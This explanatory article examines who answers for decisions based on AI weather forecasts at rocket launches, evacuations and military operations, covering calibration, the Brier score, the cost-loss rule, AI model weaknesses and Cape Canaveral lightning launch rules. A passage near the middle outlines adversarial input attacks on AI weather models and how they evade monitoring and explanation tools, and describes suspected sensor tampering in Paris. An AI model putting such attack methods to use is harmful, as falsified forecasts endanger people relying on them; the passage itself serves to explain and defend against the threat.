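# Responsibility for AI forecasts in launch, hazardous-release and military decisions

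## Who does what between a forecast and a decision

Responsibility for AI forecasts is the question of who makes a decision based on an AI model's prediction, and who answers for it if it goes badly. Rocket launches, evacuations around a toxic release and military operations all depend on the weather, and a bad decision can destroy a spacecraft or kill people. For decades, the forecasts behind these decisions came from numerical weather models, which solve the physical equations of the atmosphere on a grid. Some now come from AI weather models, which use patterns in past data instead of solving those equations.

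The arrangements for using forecasts are older than the AI models, and so is most of the evidence about how well those arrangements work. The arrangements divide the work among several people, and any account of responsibility has to start from that division.

### From instrument to order

For a launch from Cape Canaveral in Florida, forecasting starts with radar echoes, satellite pictures and readings from field mills (ground instruments that measure the electric field in the air). A weather model uses these observations to predict the state of the atmosphere some hours or days ahead. The prediction goes to a forecaster, here a launch weather officer of the 45th Weather Squadron, the US Space Force unit that forecasts for the site. According to Space Launch Delta 45's *Launch Forecast FAQs*, the officers combine models with observations, climate records, local knowledge and experience. They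 then pass on the probability of violation, which is the chance that the weather will break a launch rule during the launch window.

Someone then has to explain what the number means for the operation. At the Cape, the forecasters do this themselves. The US National Weather Service has built an advisory service around this work. *Impact-Based Decision Support Services for NWS Core Partners* (2023) defines the service as information and interpretation for officials whose decisions protect lives and livelihoods. All of these officials get the same briefing. Groups with similar concerns also get advice that fits their decision thresholds, and a few get a meteorologist who works permanently in their building. The officials keep authority over evacuations and other critical decisions.

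The decision authority is the person entitled to order or stop the action, such as a launch director or a military commander. Rocket companies need the forecast early because they must decide whether to delay or start fuelling, and a weather delay after fuelling begins can be expensive, according to a National Space Society report on a talk by a weather squadron officer. The squadron stays on the launch director's communication loop during the countdown.

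Accounts of who decides at the Cape seem to conflict because they describe two decisions, one about the weather and one about whether to launch. Melody Lovin, a launch weather officer, told Meteorological Technology International, a trade magazine, that the squadron gives the go or no-go decision and can stop a launch if the weather violates its criteria. But a weather "go" does not oblige anyone to launch, and according to the Washington Examiner's *The space weather experts who give the go-ahead on when to launch*, the customer makes the final decision. For some conditions, such as wind shear at high altitude, the officers only report or supply data, and the launch provider judges for itself.

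Review is the last step, and its findings go back to the people at the start of the process. The National Weather Service's *Impact-Based Decision Support Operations* (2024) ends each cycle of advice with an evaluation, in which the office collects comments from its own staff and the officials it advised. A serious loss leads to a more formal review. Within days after an Atlas-Centaur rocket broke up in 1987, members of a House committee had received a briefing at the space center and a review board was about to hold its first meeting.

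In principle, an AI weather model replaces only one step between observations and a decision, but in practice steps can merge. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) concerns AI systems that produce forecasts directly from observations, so distinguishing uncertainty in the observations from uncertainty in the model takes separate work. A decision-support tool (software that gives a forecast, risk estimate or recommendation to the person who decides) can also take over much of the forecaster's and adviser's work, and it may then be unclear who is responsible for the probability.

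### Authority, accountability and liability

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a lightning strike at one in a thousand. The launch director orders the launch, lightning destroys the rocket, and debris sinks a fishing boat.

The launch director had authority because she could have stopped the launch. Accountability is the duty to explain a decision afterwards and bear its consequences. It applies to more people than authority does, since a review board can ask the director why she went ahead and the forecaster how they arrived at the one-in-a-thousand estimate. Liability is the legal duty to pay compensation or face punishment. The launch company would be liable if the law required it to compensate the boat's owner.

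Different people can bear these burdens. The forecaster has to answer for a number but had no authority to order the launch. The company might have to pay even if the board finds nobody at fault. If the forecaster relied on an AI weather model, the model's developer may have influenced the number more than anyone else did, without knowing there was a launch that day.

### When a forecast is wrong

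Before anyone can be held responsible for a wrong forecast, somebody has to show that it was wrong, which is hard when the forecast is a probability. If a forecaster gives a 20% chance of a storm and the storm comes, that proves little, because storms should follow one in five such forecasts. Ebert (2007), in *Verification of Probability Forecasts*, a set of teaching slides from Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, writes that a single probability forecast is never completely correct or incorrect unless it is exactly 0% or exactly 100%.

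A long series of forecasts is another matter. Calibration is agreement between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies, so that rain follows 70% of the forecasts of 70%. Ebert's example is a year of day-ahead rain forecasts for Tampere in Finland, from 2003 and so from well before today's AI weather models. These are some of the rows:

| Forecast chance of rain | Number of forecasts | Days with rain | Observed frequency |
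|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 46 | 1 | 2% |
| 20% | 59 | 5 | 8% |
| 50% | 22 | 8 | 36% |
| 70% | 34 | 16 | 47% |
| 100% | 13 | 11 | 85% |

At every level above zero, it rained less often than forecast. A user who knows this can read "70%" as roughly a half. But it also rained on one of the 46 days with a 0% forecast. That error could matter a great deal to someone who has to keep a risk below 1%, though it hardly matters to someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella.

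Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. It rained on 23% of the days in the Tampere record, and a forecaster who gave 23% every single day would have had perfect calibration while telling nobody anything about tomorrow. The Brier score catches this. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed it at the US Weather Bureau, and in its present form it is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome:

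BS = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1. (Brier's own version runs to 2.)

If a forecaster gives a 20% chance of a storm on each of five days and a storm comes on one of them, the four quiet days contribute 0.2² = 0.04 each and the stormy day contributes 0.8² = 0.64. The Brier score is the average over the five days, 0.16. A forecaster who gave 0% every day would score 0.20. One who gave 80% on the stormy day and 5% on the others would score 0.01, far better than the constant 20%, which is calibrated but doesn't distinguish stormy days from quiet ones. Brier's paper has a real series of ten forecasts, with rain on three of the days. In the modern form of the score, those forecasts get 0.095, compared with 0.21 for a constant forecast of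 30%.

Brier devised his score because he worried that forecasters would game a scoring system by issuing forecasts they didn't believe. Under his score, forecasters do best by stating the probability they believe, and one who gives only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them is "fooling nobody but himself". A review that blames forecasters for single outcomes would again tempt them to state something other than what they believe.

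Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguishes three ways a forecast can be good: consistency (it matches what the forecaster believes), quality (it matches what happens) and value (it benefits the people who use it). It is fair to hold a forecaster responsible for consistency and, together with the model's developers, for quality, but value depends on what someone else does with the forecast.

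### The cost-loss rule

How high does a probability have to be before it is worth acting on? Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces the standard answer back to a 1922 paper by Anders Ångström. A user can pay a cost C to protect against some event. If the user does not protect and the event happens, the loss is L. Protecting costs C whatever the weather does. Not protecting costs L with probability p, which is pL on average. So the user should protect when pL is greater than C, or in other words when

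p > C/L

In one study that Richardson cites, the ratio for winter road gritting is about 0.125, so a road authority with that ratio should send out its trucks whenever the chance of ice exceeds one in eight. The ratio is 0.03 for raisin growers who have to cover drying fruit, and between 0.01 and 0.12 for airlines choosing how much fuel to load.

Under the rule, the forecaster supplies p and the decision maker supplies C and L, because a meteorologist does not know what the satellite cost or how badly the customer needs it in orbit this month. Either party's mistake can lead to a bad outcome. If the forecaster gave 0.1% in conditions that destroy rockets 3% of the time, p was wrong. If the forecaster gave a sound 3% and the director launched when the threshold should have been under 1%, the decision was wrong. A rocket can also blow up when p was right and below the threshold, in which case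 nobody made a mistake.

A forecaster can easily take over part of the user's decision. Carter (1972) notes in *Weather Forecasts, Users' Economic Expenses and Decision Strategies* that a forecaster who gives a plain yes or no normally names the more likely event, which assumes that every user has a C/L of 0.5, though few do. In Richardson's figures for a weather model's single forecast of rain five days ahead, users with a ratio near 0.3 got up to 40% of the benefit of a perfect forecast, while users below 0.2 or above 0.6 got none. Probabilities from an ensemble, a set of slightly different model runs, helped a much wider range of users because each could choose the probability at which to act.

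Forecasters can also blur the line between forecast and decision out of caution. *Forecast verification*, a reference website maintained by meteorologists, says that deliberately overforecasting a rare event may be justified when the consequences of a miss are serious, as with fog at airports. The cost-loss rule instead puts the caution in the decision, through a low threshold for acting. If a forecaster raises 0.3% to 2% to be safe and the director then applies her own cautious threshold, the caution is counted twice, and a review board cannot tell from the log who added it.

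In its simplest form, the rule assumes that protection prevents the entire loss, that everything at stake can be measured in money, and that the user cares only about the long-run average. Richardson shows that the rule still works without these assumptions. Where protection is partial, L is only the part of the loss that acting would prevent. A user who dreads a large loss acts at a lower probability than C/L. Carter makes a similar point about operators with little capital, who protect more often because they cannot survive a run of bad luck. The decision maker is responsible for all of these adjustments, and none is a reason for the forecaster to change p.

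### A worked example

The following figures are historical, come from different decades, and serve only as an illustration. Roeder and McNamara, in *A Survey Of The Lightning Launch Commit Criteria*, a paper by two members of the 45th Weather Squadron from the mid-2000s, put the cost of a scrub (calling off a launch attempt) at $150,000 to over $1 million, depending on the rocket. The 1987 accident destroyed a $78 million rocket and an $83 million military satellite, by the figures in the Los Angeles Times' *Four Lightning Bolts Linked to Electrical Failure on Rocket*. Together that is $161 million. With a scrub at $1 million,

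C/L = 1/161 ≈ 0.62%

The launch director should therefore scrub whenever the chance of losing the rocket to the weather exceeds about 0.6%, because 161 scrubs cost as much as one rocket with its satellite. At that threshold, scrubbing breaks even although 160 out of 161 scrubs would cancel a launch that would have gone well. With the cheapest scrub, at $150,000, the threshold falls to 0.09%.

Here p is the probability of losing the rocket. The squadron forecasts the probability of violation, which is the chance that the weather will break a launch rule, and a 40% probability of violation does not mean a 40% chance of losing the rocket. The calculation also leaves out two effects of postponing a launch that Roeder and McNamara mention, delays to later launches and the strain of repeated attempts on the crews. Among the risks of launching, it leaves out danger to people on the ground, which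 L does not include.

The number of members in an ensemble limits how fine a probability it can supply. *MW-Nowcast* (2026), which describes an AI system for forecasting extreme rain up to six hours ahead, calculates p in the usual way for ensembles, as the share of members that exceed a rain threshold. With 50 members, p can be 0% or 2% but nothing in between. A nonzero probability as low as 1 in 161, or about 0.6%, requires at least 161 members. Long before AI ensembles, Richardson concluded from idealised calculations that ensembles of several hundred members can still bring benefits for rare events and users with low C/L.

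Besides size, a low C/L can limit a forecast's value. *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) tested AI forecasts of rain, wind speed and large-scale pressure patterns, and found that they offered little value to users with a C/L below 0.01. In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting*, a day-ahead AI ensemble had value for ratios from 0.01 to 0.89, compared with 0.06 to 0.56 for a single forecast. For strong winds, the ensemble had value only from 0.04 to 0.25. A threshold of 0.6% (0.006) is below all of these ranges, though the results do not concern lightning near a launch pad, where forecasts could do better or worse.

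Launch sites use launch commit criteria, written conditions that must all hold before a rocket may launch. The weather officers must be "clear and convinced" that none of the lightning rules is violated. This keeps the day's work manageable, because directors do not have to estimate p to a fraction of a percent during a countdown. It also means that the people who wrote the rules did much of the weighing of C against L years earlier.

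### What a track record can certify

A clean record may show that the risk is low enough, but it doesn't show that the risk is zero. Roeder and McNamara report that, since the 1987 accident, no rocket launched under the modern rules had triggered a lightning strike. If each launch has a probability p of ending in a loss, the chance of n launches without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which is the highest risk consistent with a clean record of n launches at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to fellow surgeons, some of whom claimed series of operations with no deaths or complications.

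For a threshold of 1 in 161, the rule requires 3 × 161, or about 480, launches without a loss. At 30 launches a year, roughly the rate in Roeder and McNamara's paper, that takes 16 years. The lower threshold, for a $150,000 scrub, requires more than 3,200 launches, which would take over a century.

Even then, the calculation holds only for independent trials with a constant probability, as specified in O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, an extract from a statistics textbook. Launches don't meet these requirements, because rockets and launch rules change. Roeder and McNamara list major revisions of the lightning rules in 1988, 1993–94 and 1998, with more to follow. A new or retrained AI weather model changes the conditions again, so strictly speaking the count starts over. Developers can quickly build a record of the new model's forecasts by running it on decades of past weather, but no rocket was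 launched on the basis of those forecasts.

The record is also incomplete because when a director calls off a launch, nobody learns whether lightning would have struck. All the successes and losses come from days when the rules allowed a launch, so a clean record reflects the combined performance of the rules, the forecasters and the rockets, and can't be used to judge the model separately.

A single loss would not settle the matter the other way either. If the true risk were exactly 1 in 161, a run of 100 launches would have a 46% chance of at least one loss. The Brier score also doesn't help much with events this rare. A forecaster who always gave 0% would score 0.00621, and one who always gave the true 0.62% would score 0.00617. Both scores look excellent, and the difference between them would be too small to distinguish from noise. Ebert warns that the rarer the event, the easier it is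 to score well without skill.

For everyday probabilities, however, a record is good evidence. A hundred independent 20% forecasts of a storm should be followed by about 20 storms, give or take 8. If 35 followed, bad luck could not plausibly explain the difference, and the forecaster or the model would be at fault. Tampere produced 59 forecasts of 20% in one year, and at that rate an office could collect a hundred in less than two years.

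None of this tests the decisions. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025) proposes a way to include them when evaluating ensemble forecasts of any origin. The evaluator calculates the cost that the forecast implied for the best available action and compares it with the cost that followed. This is done for each forecast separately, because an average can hide poor individual cases. A review board could try the same with launches or evacuations. It would need the probability as the forecaster issued it and the C and L that the decision authority had in mind, written down before anyone knew the outcome.

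## How AI weather models work and how they go wrong

A review board can fairly blame a forecaster for passing on an AI weather model's error only if the forecaster had some way of noticing it in time. The evidence available beforehand ranges from plenty to almost none, largely because of how developers build the models.

### From past weather to a forecast

Developers train an AI weather model on a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather on a global grid that combines old observations with a numerical weather model. Most current models use reanalyses that span many decades, according to the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* (2026). The model receives the state of the atmosphere at one moment and predicts the state a few hours later. Training software compares the prediction with the reanalysis for that later time, adjusts the model's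 weights (its internal numbers) to reduce the error, and repeats the process with the next example.

The trained model starts from an analysis, which is the best estimate of the atmosphere's present state, and predicts the state a few hours later. It then uses that prediction as the input for the next step. A 15-day forecast takes 60 six-hour steps, and an error in an early step carries over into all the later ones.

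A numerical weather model also moves forward in steps from an analysis, but it solves physical equations at each step, which takes a supercomputer. This difference affects how developers can trace errors, as Mahendran, Schmidt and Benn-Maksimovic (2026) explain in *Explainability and Adversarial Vulnerability in AI-Based Weather Forecasting Systems*, a white paper for the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). If a numerical model keeps getting rainfall wrong, its developers can examine the terms that deal with moisture, but an AI model has no such terms. Mahendran and colleagues concede that the contrast is weaker in practice, because numerical models have become very complicated and rely on tuned settings for processes smaller than a grid square. AI models also still depend on numerical ones, which help to produce their training data and usually the analysis they start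 from.

The members of an AI ensemble need to differ from each other. Developers can start the model from slightly different analyses or use slightly different versions of the model. NOAA, the US agency that includes the National Weather Service, did both in a 31-member demonstration ensemble. It trained GraphCast, a model from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, further on NOAA's own analyses and saved the weights at several points during this training. DeepMind's hurricane model is designed to generate varied forecasts. According to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), it produced 50 at a time in 2025 and 1,000 in 2026.

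An ensemble estimates the probability of an event as the share of its members in which the event happens, so the smallest probability above zero is 3.2% with 31 members and 0.1% with 1,000. The larger ensemble can resolve the 0.6% launch threshold in the worked example above, but checking whether its 0.6% forecasts are calibrated would require thousands of such forecasts.

### Where skill stands in 2026

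NOAA put three AI-based systems into operation in December 2025. The AIGFS produces a single global forecast. According to NOAA's announcement (*NOAA Deploys New Generation of AI-Driven Global Weather Models*, Ocean News), it uses 0.3% of the computing resources of the GFS, the agency's main numerical model, and finishes a 16-day forecast in about 40 minutes. The AIGEFS is a 31-member ensemble that uses 9% of the resources of its numerical counterpart. The announcement is inconsistent about its skill, giving a gain of 18 to 24 hours in one place and "comparable" skill in another. The HGEFS combines the 31 AI members with 31 numerical ones, and it outperformed both the AI and the numerical ensemble on most measures.

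Speed matters because forecasters work to a deadline. The US National Hurricane Center issues each forecast three hours after the observations it is based on, about an hour before the matching GFS run finishes. Its forecasters therefore use the previous run, shifted to fit the storm's current position.

Version 1.0 of the AIGFS predicted tropical storm tracks better than the GFS at longer lead times, but it predicted intensity less well. Version 1.1 replaced it on 27 July 2026. The National Weather Service's *Service Change Notice 26-68* (2026) reports better intensity forecasts from the new version but gives no figures.

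DeepMind's hurricane model has a stronger record. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, compared it with the Hurricane Center's official forecasts for the 2025 season. These are the average errors in the position of Atlantic storms, in nautical miles:

| Lead time | Official forecast | DeepMind | GFS (numerical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 31.1 | 26.4 | 46.0 |
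| 48 hours | 49.2 | 41.4 | 78.9 |
| 72 hours | 81.4 | 66.5 | 128.6 |
| 96 hours | 113.9 | 111.7 | 221.3 |
| 120 hours | 168.5 | 173.1 | 362.3 |

In the eastern North Pacific, DeepMind's five-day track error was 22% smaller than the official forecast's. The two were about equally accurate on Atlantic storm intensity. Hogsett's claim in the Q&A that the official forecast surpasses any individual model does not fit these numbers, at least for tracks.

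The forecasters had AI models among their tools in 2025, so the comparison does not separate human skill from machine skill. The evaluators are also not wholly independent of the developer. Cangialosi and Martinez co-wrote DeepMind's paper on the model, as did James Franklin, a former Hurricane Center branch chief who compiled figures for 2026. Still, these errors are distances on a map, which leaves evaluators little room to favour the model.

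Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports Franklin's figures up to 6 September 2026. DeepMind's track forecasts were beating the official ones by up to 30% at five days, and its intensity forecasts were about as good as the official ones. WeatherNext 3, a newer DeepMind system with 64 members, was running experimentally.

### Errors that a track record reveals

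The best-documented failure is that many AI models make storms too weak. This happens because the models are usually trained to minimise the average squared error. Suppose a storm with winds of 100 knots is equally likely to pass over town A or town B. A model that puts the full storm over A is exactly right half the time. The other half, it is wrong by 100 knots in both towns, for a total squared error of 100² + 100² = 20,000, so its average is 10,000. A model that puts 50 knots over each town always gets 50² + 50² = 5,000. Training therefore favours the blurred forecast, even though 50 knots in both towns cannot happen. Squared error works well in the Brier score because it is applied there to probabilities, and a 50% chance for each town is an honest forecast.

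In tests reported in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (2025), GraphCast placed Hurricane Ian (2022) within about 125 km five days ahead but made it unrealistically weak. After retraining with a new objective that scores the strength of weather features separately from their position, the model no longer weakened storms beyond the bias already present in ECMWF's data. Version 1.1 of the AIGFS uses an objective of this kind.

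ECMWF's AI model, the AIFS, had the same weakness. In the 2025 season its intensity forecasts were worse than a simple estimate from past storms, according to Local 10. In August 2026 the centre's developers introduced a correction that cut the error by a factor of three in tests on 2025 storms. It covers only the single forecast, not yet the ensemble. *AIFS-TC* (2026) describes a correction of this sort, trained on the model's errors from 2016 to 2024. The paper's first author specified the goal, the data and the measure of success in ordinary language, and an AI coding agent did the rest. People checked the results, but no person designed the correction in detail.

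When the AIGFS went live, NOAA announced that it tended to forecast storms too weak, so anyone who took a weak storm from version 1.0 at face value was ignoring a published warning. In June 2026 the agency also added web pages that track how its AI models perform, under the National Weather Service's *Service Change Notice 26-60* (2026). But a forecaster who knows the average bias still doesn't know how wrong today's forecast is, and version 1.1 arrived after about seven months, so much of the experience with version 1.0 no longer applied. NOAA's documents are also inconsistent about which version fixed what. Its *Change Log* credits version 1.0 with the new training objective and with intensity forecasts comparable to the GFS, which contradicts both the original announcement and the July notice. A forecaster who relied on the log would have trusted version 1.0 too much, and whoever wrote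 the log would be at fault.

Coarse detail is another limit forecasters can know about in advance. Each square on DeepMind's grid is 28 km across, wide enough to hide a thunderstorm beside a launch pad or a valley that channels a gas cloud. The problem predates AI. In the 2025 Atlantic figures, ECMWF's global numerical model missed storm intensity at 48 hours by 24.3 knots on average, compared with 22.9 for a baseline that used only past storm behaviour. One of NOAA's specialised hurricane models, which use finer grids, missed by 15.5 knots.

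DeepMind's model predicts storm intensity well despite its coarse grid. This may be partly because its developers trained it on records of nearly 5,000 historical storms as well as on global weather, but Google DeepMind calls a full explanation an open research question. A forecaster can tell from the grid size which features are too small for the model to map, but grid size is a poor guide to what the model can predict.

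### Errors that show on the day

Forecasters can spot some errors by comparing the latest forecast with earlier ones. Hurricane Lowell passed close to Hawaii in September 2026 after its track had shifted east over three days. DeepMind's model had the lowest average track error for the storm, but its forecasts jumped back and forth before settling. The official forecast moved steadily east and, in Franklin's view, reached the right track sooner.

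When a model's forecast jumps, hurricane forecasters deliberately hold back from following it until they can tell whether the change is real or temporary. They accept some loss of accuracy because officials find it hard to plan an evacuation around a forecast that swings every six hours. This practice is hard to reconcile with the idea, from Murphy's list, that a good forecast matches what the forecaster believes. If forecasters already believe the new track but move their forecast only halfway towards it, they are making a small part of the user's decision.

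A forecast can also contradict itself. In a numerical model, equations tie wind to pressure, so a deep low must come with strong winds. An AI model reproduces that link only as far as it learned it in training. Mahendran and colleagues warn that chance correlations in the training data can lead to physically impossible predictions. A correction such as AIFS-TC can also create a mismatch, because it changes the storm's peak wind and central pressure but not the underlying weather map. The briefing might then give hurricane-force winds for a storm that looks much weaker on the map. Forecasters can catch this kind of error without new observations if they check the parts of the forecast against each other.

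Bad observations are harder to catch because the evidence isn't in the forecast itself. On the evening of 15 April 2026, the temperature at the French weather service's station at Paris Charles de Gaulle airport had peaked at 18.8°C and started to fall. It then jumped from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes while humidity fell sharply, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). A similar spike had occurred on 6 April. The readings settled bets on the prediction market Polymarket, where one user made a profit of $21,398 on a $119 stake, according to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026).

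The evidence of tampering is strong but circumstantial. According to a French data firm cited by NPR, no other station in the area recorded the spike. Warming a pocket of air without adding moisture lowers its relative humidity, so the drop in humidity is consistent with a heat source held near the sensor. After its technicians examined the data and the station, the weather service filed a complaint for what its statement to CNN called "tampering of an automated data processing system" (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*). Police were still investigating in late April. The hairdryer and lighter mentioned in retellings were guesses from online forums.

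Forum users and Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist whose company certifies insurance contracts tied to the station's readings, were among those who raised the alarm. Hallali was watching that one sensor because money depended on it. Forecasters who receive data from thousands of stations cannot watch each one, so they rely on automatic checks in data assimilation, the process that merges observations into an analysis. These checks compare each reading with a short-range forecast and with readings from neighbouring stations, and a five-degree jump at a single station stands out in both comparisons. None of the news reports mentions a forecast that went wrong because of the Paris readings.

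An AI model that starts from an analysis produced by data assimilation benefits from the checks that process applies to observations. ECMWF is also exploring AI systems that forecast directly from observations, without data assimilation. Operators of these systems need another way to filter out bad readings, because the forecaster will not see the raw data.

### Errors with little or no warning

Training data contain few extreme events and no unprecedented ones. At any one place, an event with a 1% chance of happening each year has a 67% chance (0.99⁴⁰) of being absent from 40 years of data. A global model can learn from similar events elsewhere, but the most extreme ones are rare everywhere. NOAA's plan for its AI models, *Office of Modeling and Development (OMD) AI/ML Modeling Strategy (2026-2031)* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2026), calls for special training sets of high-impact events.

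Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025, is the most encouraging case so far. It strengthened very quickly and reached Category 5, the top of the scale. DeepMind's model forecast the storm's track better than any other individual model and was level with or slightly ahead of the official forecast, according to Hurricane Center slides published by NOAA. DeepMind says its model also helped forecasters predict the rapid strengthening. But the historical record contains other Category 5 storms, so Melissa provides little evidence of how well AI models would forecast a storm stronger than any in the data.

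During an unprecedented event, a forecaster may well notice that the weather is unusual but cannot tell how large the AI model's error will be, or in which direction, because there are no comparable past forecasts. A numerical model provides a partial check because its equations still hold in conditions that nobody has observed, although its developers tuned some of its settings on ordinary weather.

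A deliberate attack on a model's input might leave no visible sign at all. Training adjusts the weights to make the error smaller. An attacker leaves the weights alone and uses the same mathematics to find a small change in the input that makes the error larger:

- Training: choose w to minimise L(f_w(x), y)
- Attack: choose δ to maximise L(f_w(x + δ), y), with δ no larger than ordinary measurement noise

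Here x is the input, w the weights, f_w(x) the forecast, y the weather that follows and L the error. An attacker who doesn't know y can instead aim for a chosen false forecast, such as a hurricane when none is coming or a calm day when a hurricane is coming.

Researchers have demonstrated such an attack on GenCast, an earlier DeepMind ensemble model. It alters less than 0.1% of the measurements, about as many as someone could alter by tampering with a single weather satellite, and the changes look like natural noise. The attacker needs the model's weights, which are public for most leading AI weather models. DeepMind released the weights of its hurricane model in August 2026. Mahendran and colleagues think the same attack on a numerical model is possible in principle but too expensive and slow to be feasible.

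They also stress that the threat is theoretical so far. Nobody has observed such an attack on a working forecast system, and an attacker would first have to break into a satellite, a data link or a computing centre. Monitoring catches crude changes, but the GenCast attack was designed to get past it. Developers can train an image-recognition model to ignore small alterations to a picture, but training a weather model to ignore small changes could make its ordinary forecasts worse, because the real atmosphere responds to them.

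Software that explains a forecast, for example by highlighting the regions that influenced it most, would not necessarily expose the attack either. Small changes in the input can greatly alter the explanation while barely changing the forecast, and an attacker can manipulate the explanation too. A deceived forecaster would have seen clean-looking data and a plausible weather map. The people who could have prevented the error are those who secure the data and those who chose to rely on one model.

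### When the models agree

Forecasters often judge how far to trust a model by comparing it with others, but agreement is reassuring only if the models tend to make different mistakes. *GraphCast* (2022) reported that its model predicted storm tracks better than ECMWF's numerical model in early tests, and the Ian case later showed that it could make a storm too weak. *AIFS* (2024) found that ECMWF's AI model predicted storm positions better and intensity worse in 2022 and 2023, and traced the model's blurring to the squared-error objective. Version 1.0 of NOAA's AIGFS, which developers built from GraphCast, also predicted tracks better and intensity worse. If all three had predicted a weak hurricane, a forecaster might have counted the forecasts as three independent pieces of evidence, when a single flaw in training could explain them all.

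Members of an ensemble can also share errors. Suppose, as an invented example, that 31 members' wind forecasts are each typically off by 10 knots, and that 90% of the variance of those errors is common to all of them. The members will then scatter by only about 3 knots around their average (10 × √0.1), while the average is typically off by about 9.5 knots. Members that come from one fine-tuned model are bound to share some errors, and the spread does not measure them.

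Comparing an AI model with a numerical one is a better test. Hogsett values the combination because the two kinds of model make different types of errors, and the HGEFS results support him. But even this comparison cannot expose a mistake in the analysis. If a false reading gets past the checks, both kinds of model may start from it and produce the same wrong forecast.

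## Launch weather rules and who can stop a launch

The last weather check before a launch from Cape Canaveral relies on measurements rather than models. Forecasts help rocket companies plan in the days before, but in the final hours weather officers check readings from radars, aircraft and ground instruments against written rules. Most of these rules concern lightning that the rocket itself can trigger.

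### How a rocket triggers lightning

A rocket can trigger lightning in a much weaker electric field than a cloud needs to produce it naturally, because the rocket and its hot exhaust form a long conductor that concentrates the field around it until the air breaks down. Roeder and McNamara estimate that this strengthens the field more than a hundredfold, so a field one hundredth as strong as natural lightning requires can be enough. The fair-weather field, a few hundred volts per metre, is too weak to trigger lightning this way.

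A sky without thunderstorms can still be dangerous. Willett, Merceret and colleagues explain in *Rationales for the Lightning Launch Commit Criteria* (2016) that rockets and aircraft trigger most of the strikes that hit them in flight, usually in clouds that are producing no lightning, which makes the strikes hard to predict. Launch records are consistent with this. Vandenberg in California has some of the fewest thunderstorms in the United States and Cape Canaveral some of the most, yet before 1998, 5.4% of launches at Vandenberg and 4.7% at the Cape were scrubbed under the lightning rules.

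NASA discovered the danger in November 1969, when Apollo 12 triggered lightning 36.5 seconds after liftoff and again at 52 seconds. Until then, the only lightning rule had been to avoid thunderstorm clouds. *Sensitivity of the Space Program to Weather Elements*, part of a 1988 report by a National Research Council panel, says the strikes temporarily disabled three fuel cells and the spacecraft's ability to determine its orientation, and permanently disabled nine sensors. The crew completed the mission. Engineers could in principle protect a rocket against such strikes, but for most spacecraft this would be too expensive and heavy, so launch teams have to avoid the weather that causes them.

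### The ten criteria

The Lightning Advisory Panel, a group of scientists who study atmospheric electricity, develops the lightning launch commit criteria, and NASA publishes them as a technical standard, NASA-STD-4010A (NASA, 2023). In the table, an anvil cloud is the sheet of cloud that spreads from the top of a storm, and a debris cloud is what remains when a storm decays. Triboelectrification is the charging of a rocket by collisions with ice particles. Distances are in nautical miles (1 nautical mile is 1.85 km).

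| Criterion | Main restriction, leaving out most exceptions |
|---|---|
| Lightning | Wait 30 minutes after lightning within 10 miles of the flight path |
| Surface electric fields | Wait 15 minutes after a field mill within 5 miles reads 1,000 volts per metre or more |
| Cumulus clouds | Do not fly through a cloud whose top is at +5°C or colder. Stay more than 5 miles from tops at −10°C and 10 miles from tops at −20°C |
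| Attached anvil clouds | Do not fly through or within 3 miles. Farther out, wait up to 3 hours after lightning |
| Detached anvil clouds | Do not fly through until 4 hours after the cloud's last lightning and 3 hours after it left the storm |
| Debris clouds | Do not fly through or within 3 miles for 3 hours after the cloud formed or last produced lightning |
| Disturbed weather | Do not fly through the clouds of a front or similar system if they reach below 0°C and there is moderate rain or melting ice within 5 miles |
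| Thick cloud layers | Do not fly through a layer at least 1.4 km thick with any part between 0°C and −20°C |
| Smoke plumes | Do not fly through a cumulus cloud that grew from smoke until 60 minutes after it leaves the plume |
| Triboelectrification | Do not fly through cloud at −10°C or colder at 910 metres per second or slower, unless the rocket has protection against charging |

None of the ten rules uses a forecast. They depend on what the clouds, electric field and radar echoes are like now, or were like over the past few minutes or hours.

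The criteria also depend on each other. The panel relaxed the rule for attached anvils on the assumption that the cumulus rule would keep the rocket away from the storm itself. An engineer who replaced the cumulus rule with an AI model could therefore weaken the anvil rule, even if its wording stayed the same.

The rule for thick cloud layers depends on a layer's thickness and temperature. Temperatures between 0°C and −20°C matter because water drops and ice can exist together in that range, and most of the dangerous charge builds up in such mixtures. Suppose the flight path crosses a cloud layer between 3,000 and 4,600 metres, and the temperature falls to 0°C at 4,000 metres. The layer is 1,600 metres thick and its upper part is below freezing, so the rule forbids a launch unless an exception applies.

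One exception covers high, icy cloud that is entirely at −15°C or colder, but this cloud is too warm to qualify. The other depends on radar reflectivity, which measures in dBZ how strongly the drops and ice in a cloud return a radar beam. The launch can go ahead if every part of the layer within 5 miles of the flight path returns less than 0 dBZ, or if the highest reflectivity above the freezing level has stayed below 7.5 dBZ for an hour everywhere within 2 miles. If the strongest echo in the past hour was 5 dBZ, the layer fails the first test but passes the second, so the rocket may fly through it.

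If rain wets the dome that covers the radar and weakens the beam, the standard does not allow the officers to use the readings. They then lose the exception and the rocket has to wait, even though the cloud has not changed. Rain falling from a higher layer into this one could also delay the launch, because the officers would have to measure the thickness from the base of the lower layer to the top of the upper one, including the gap.

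### Doubt means no launch

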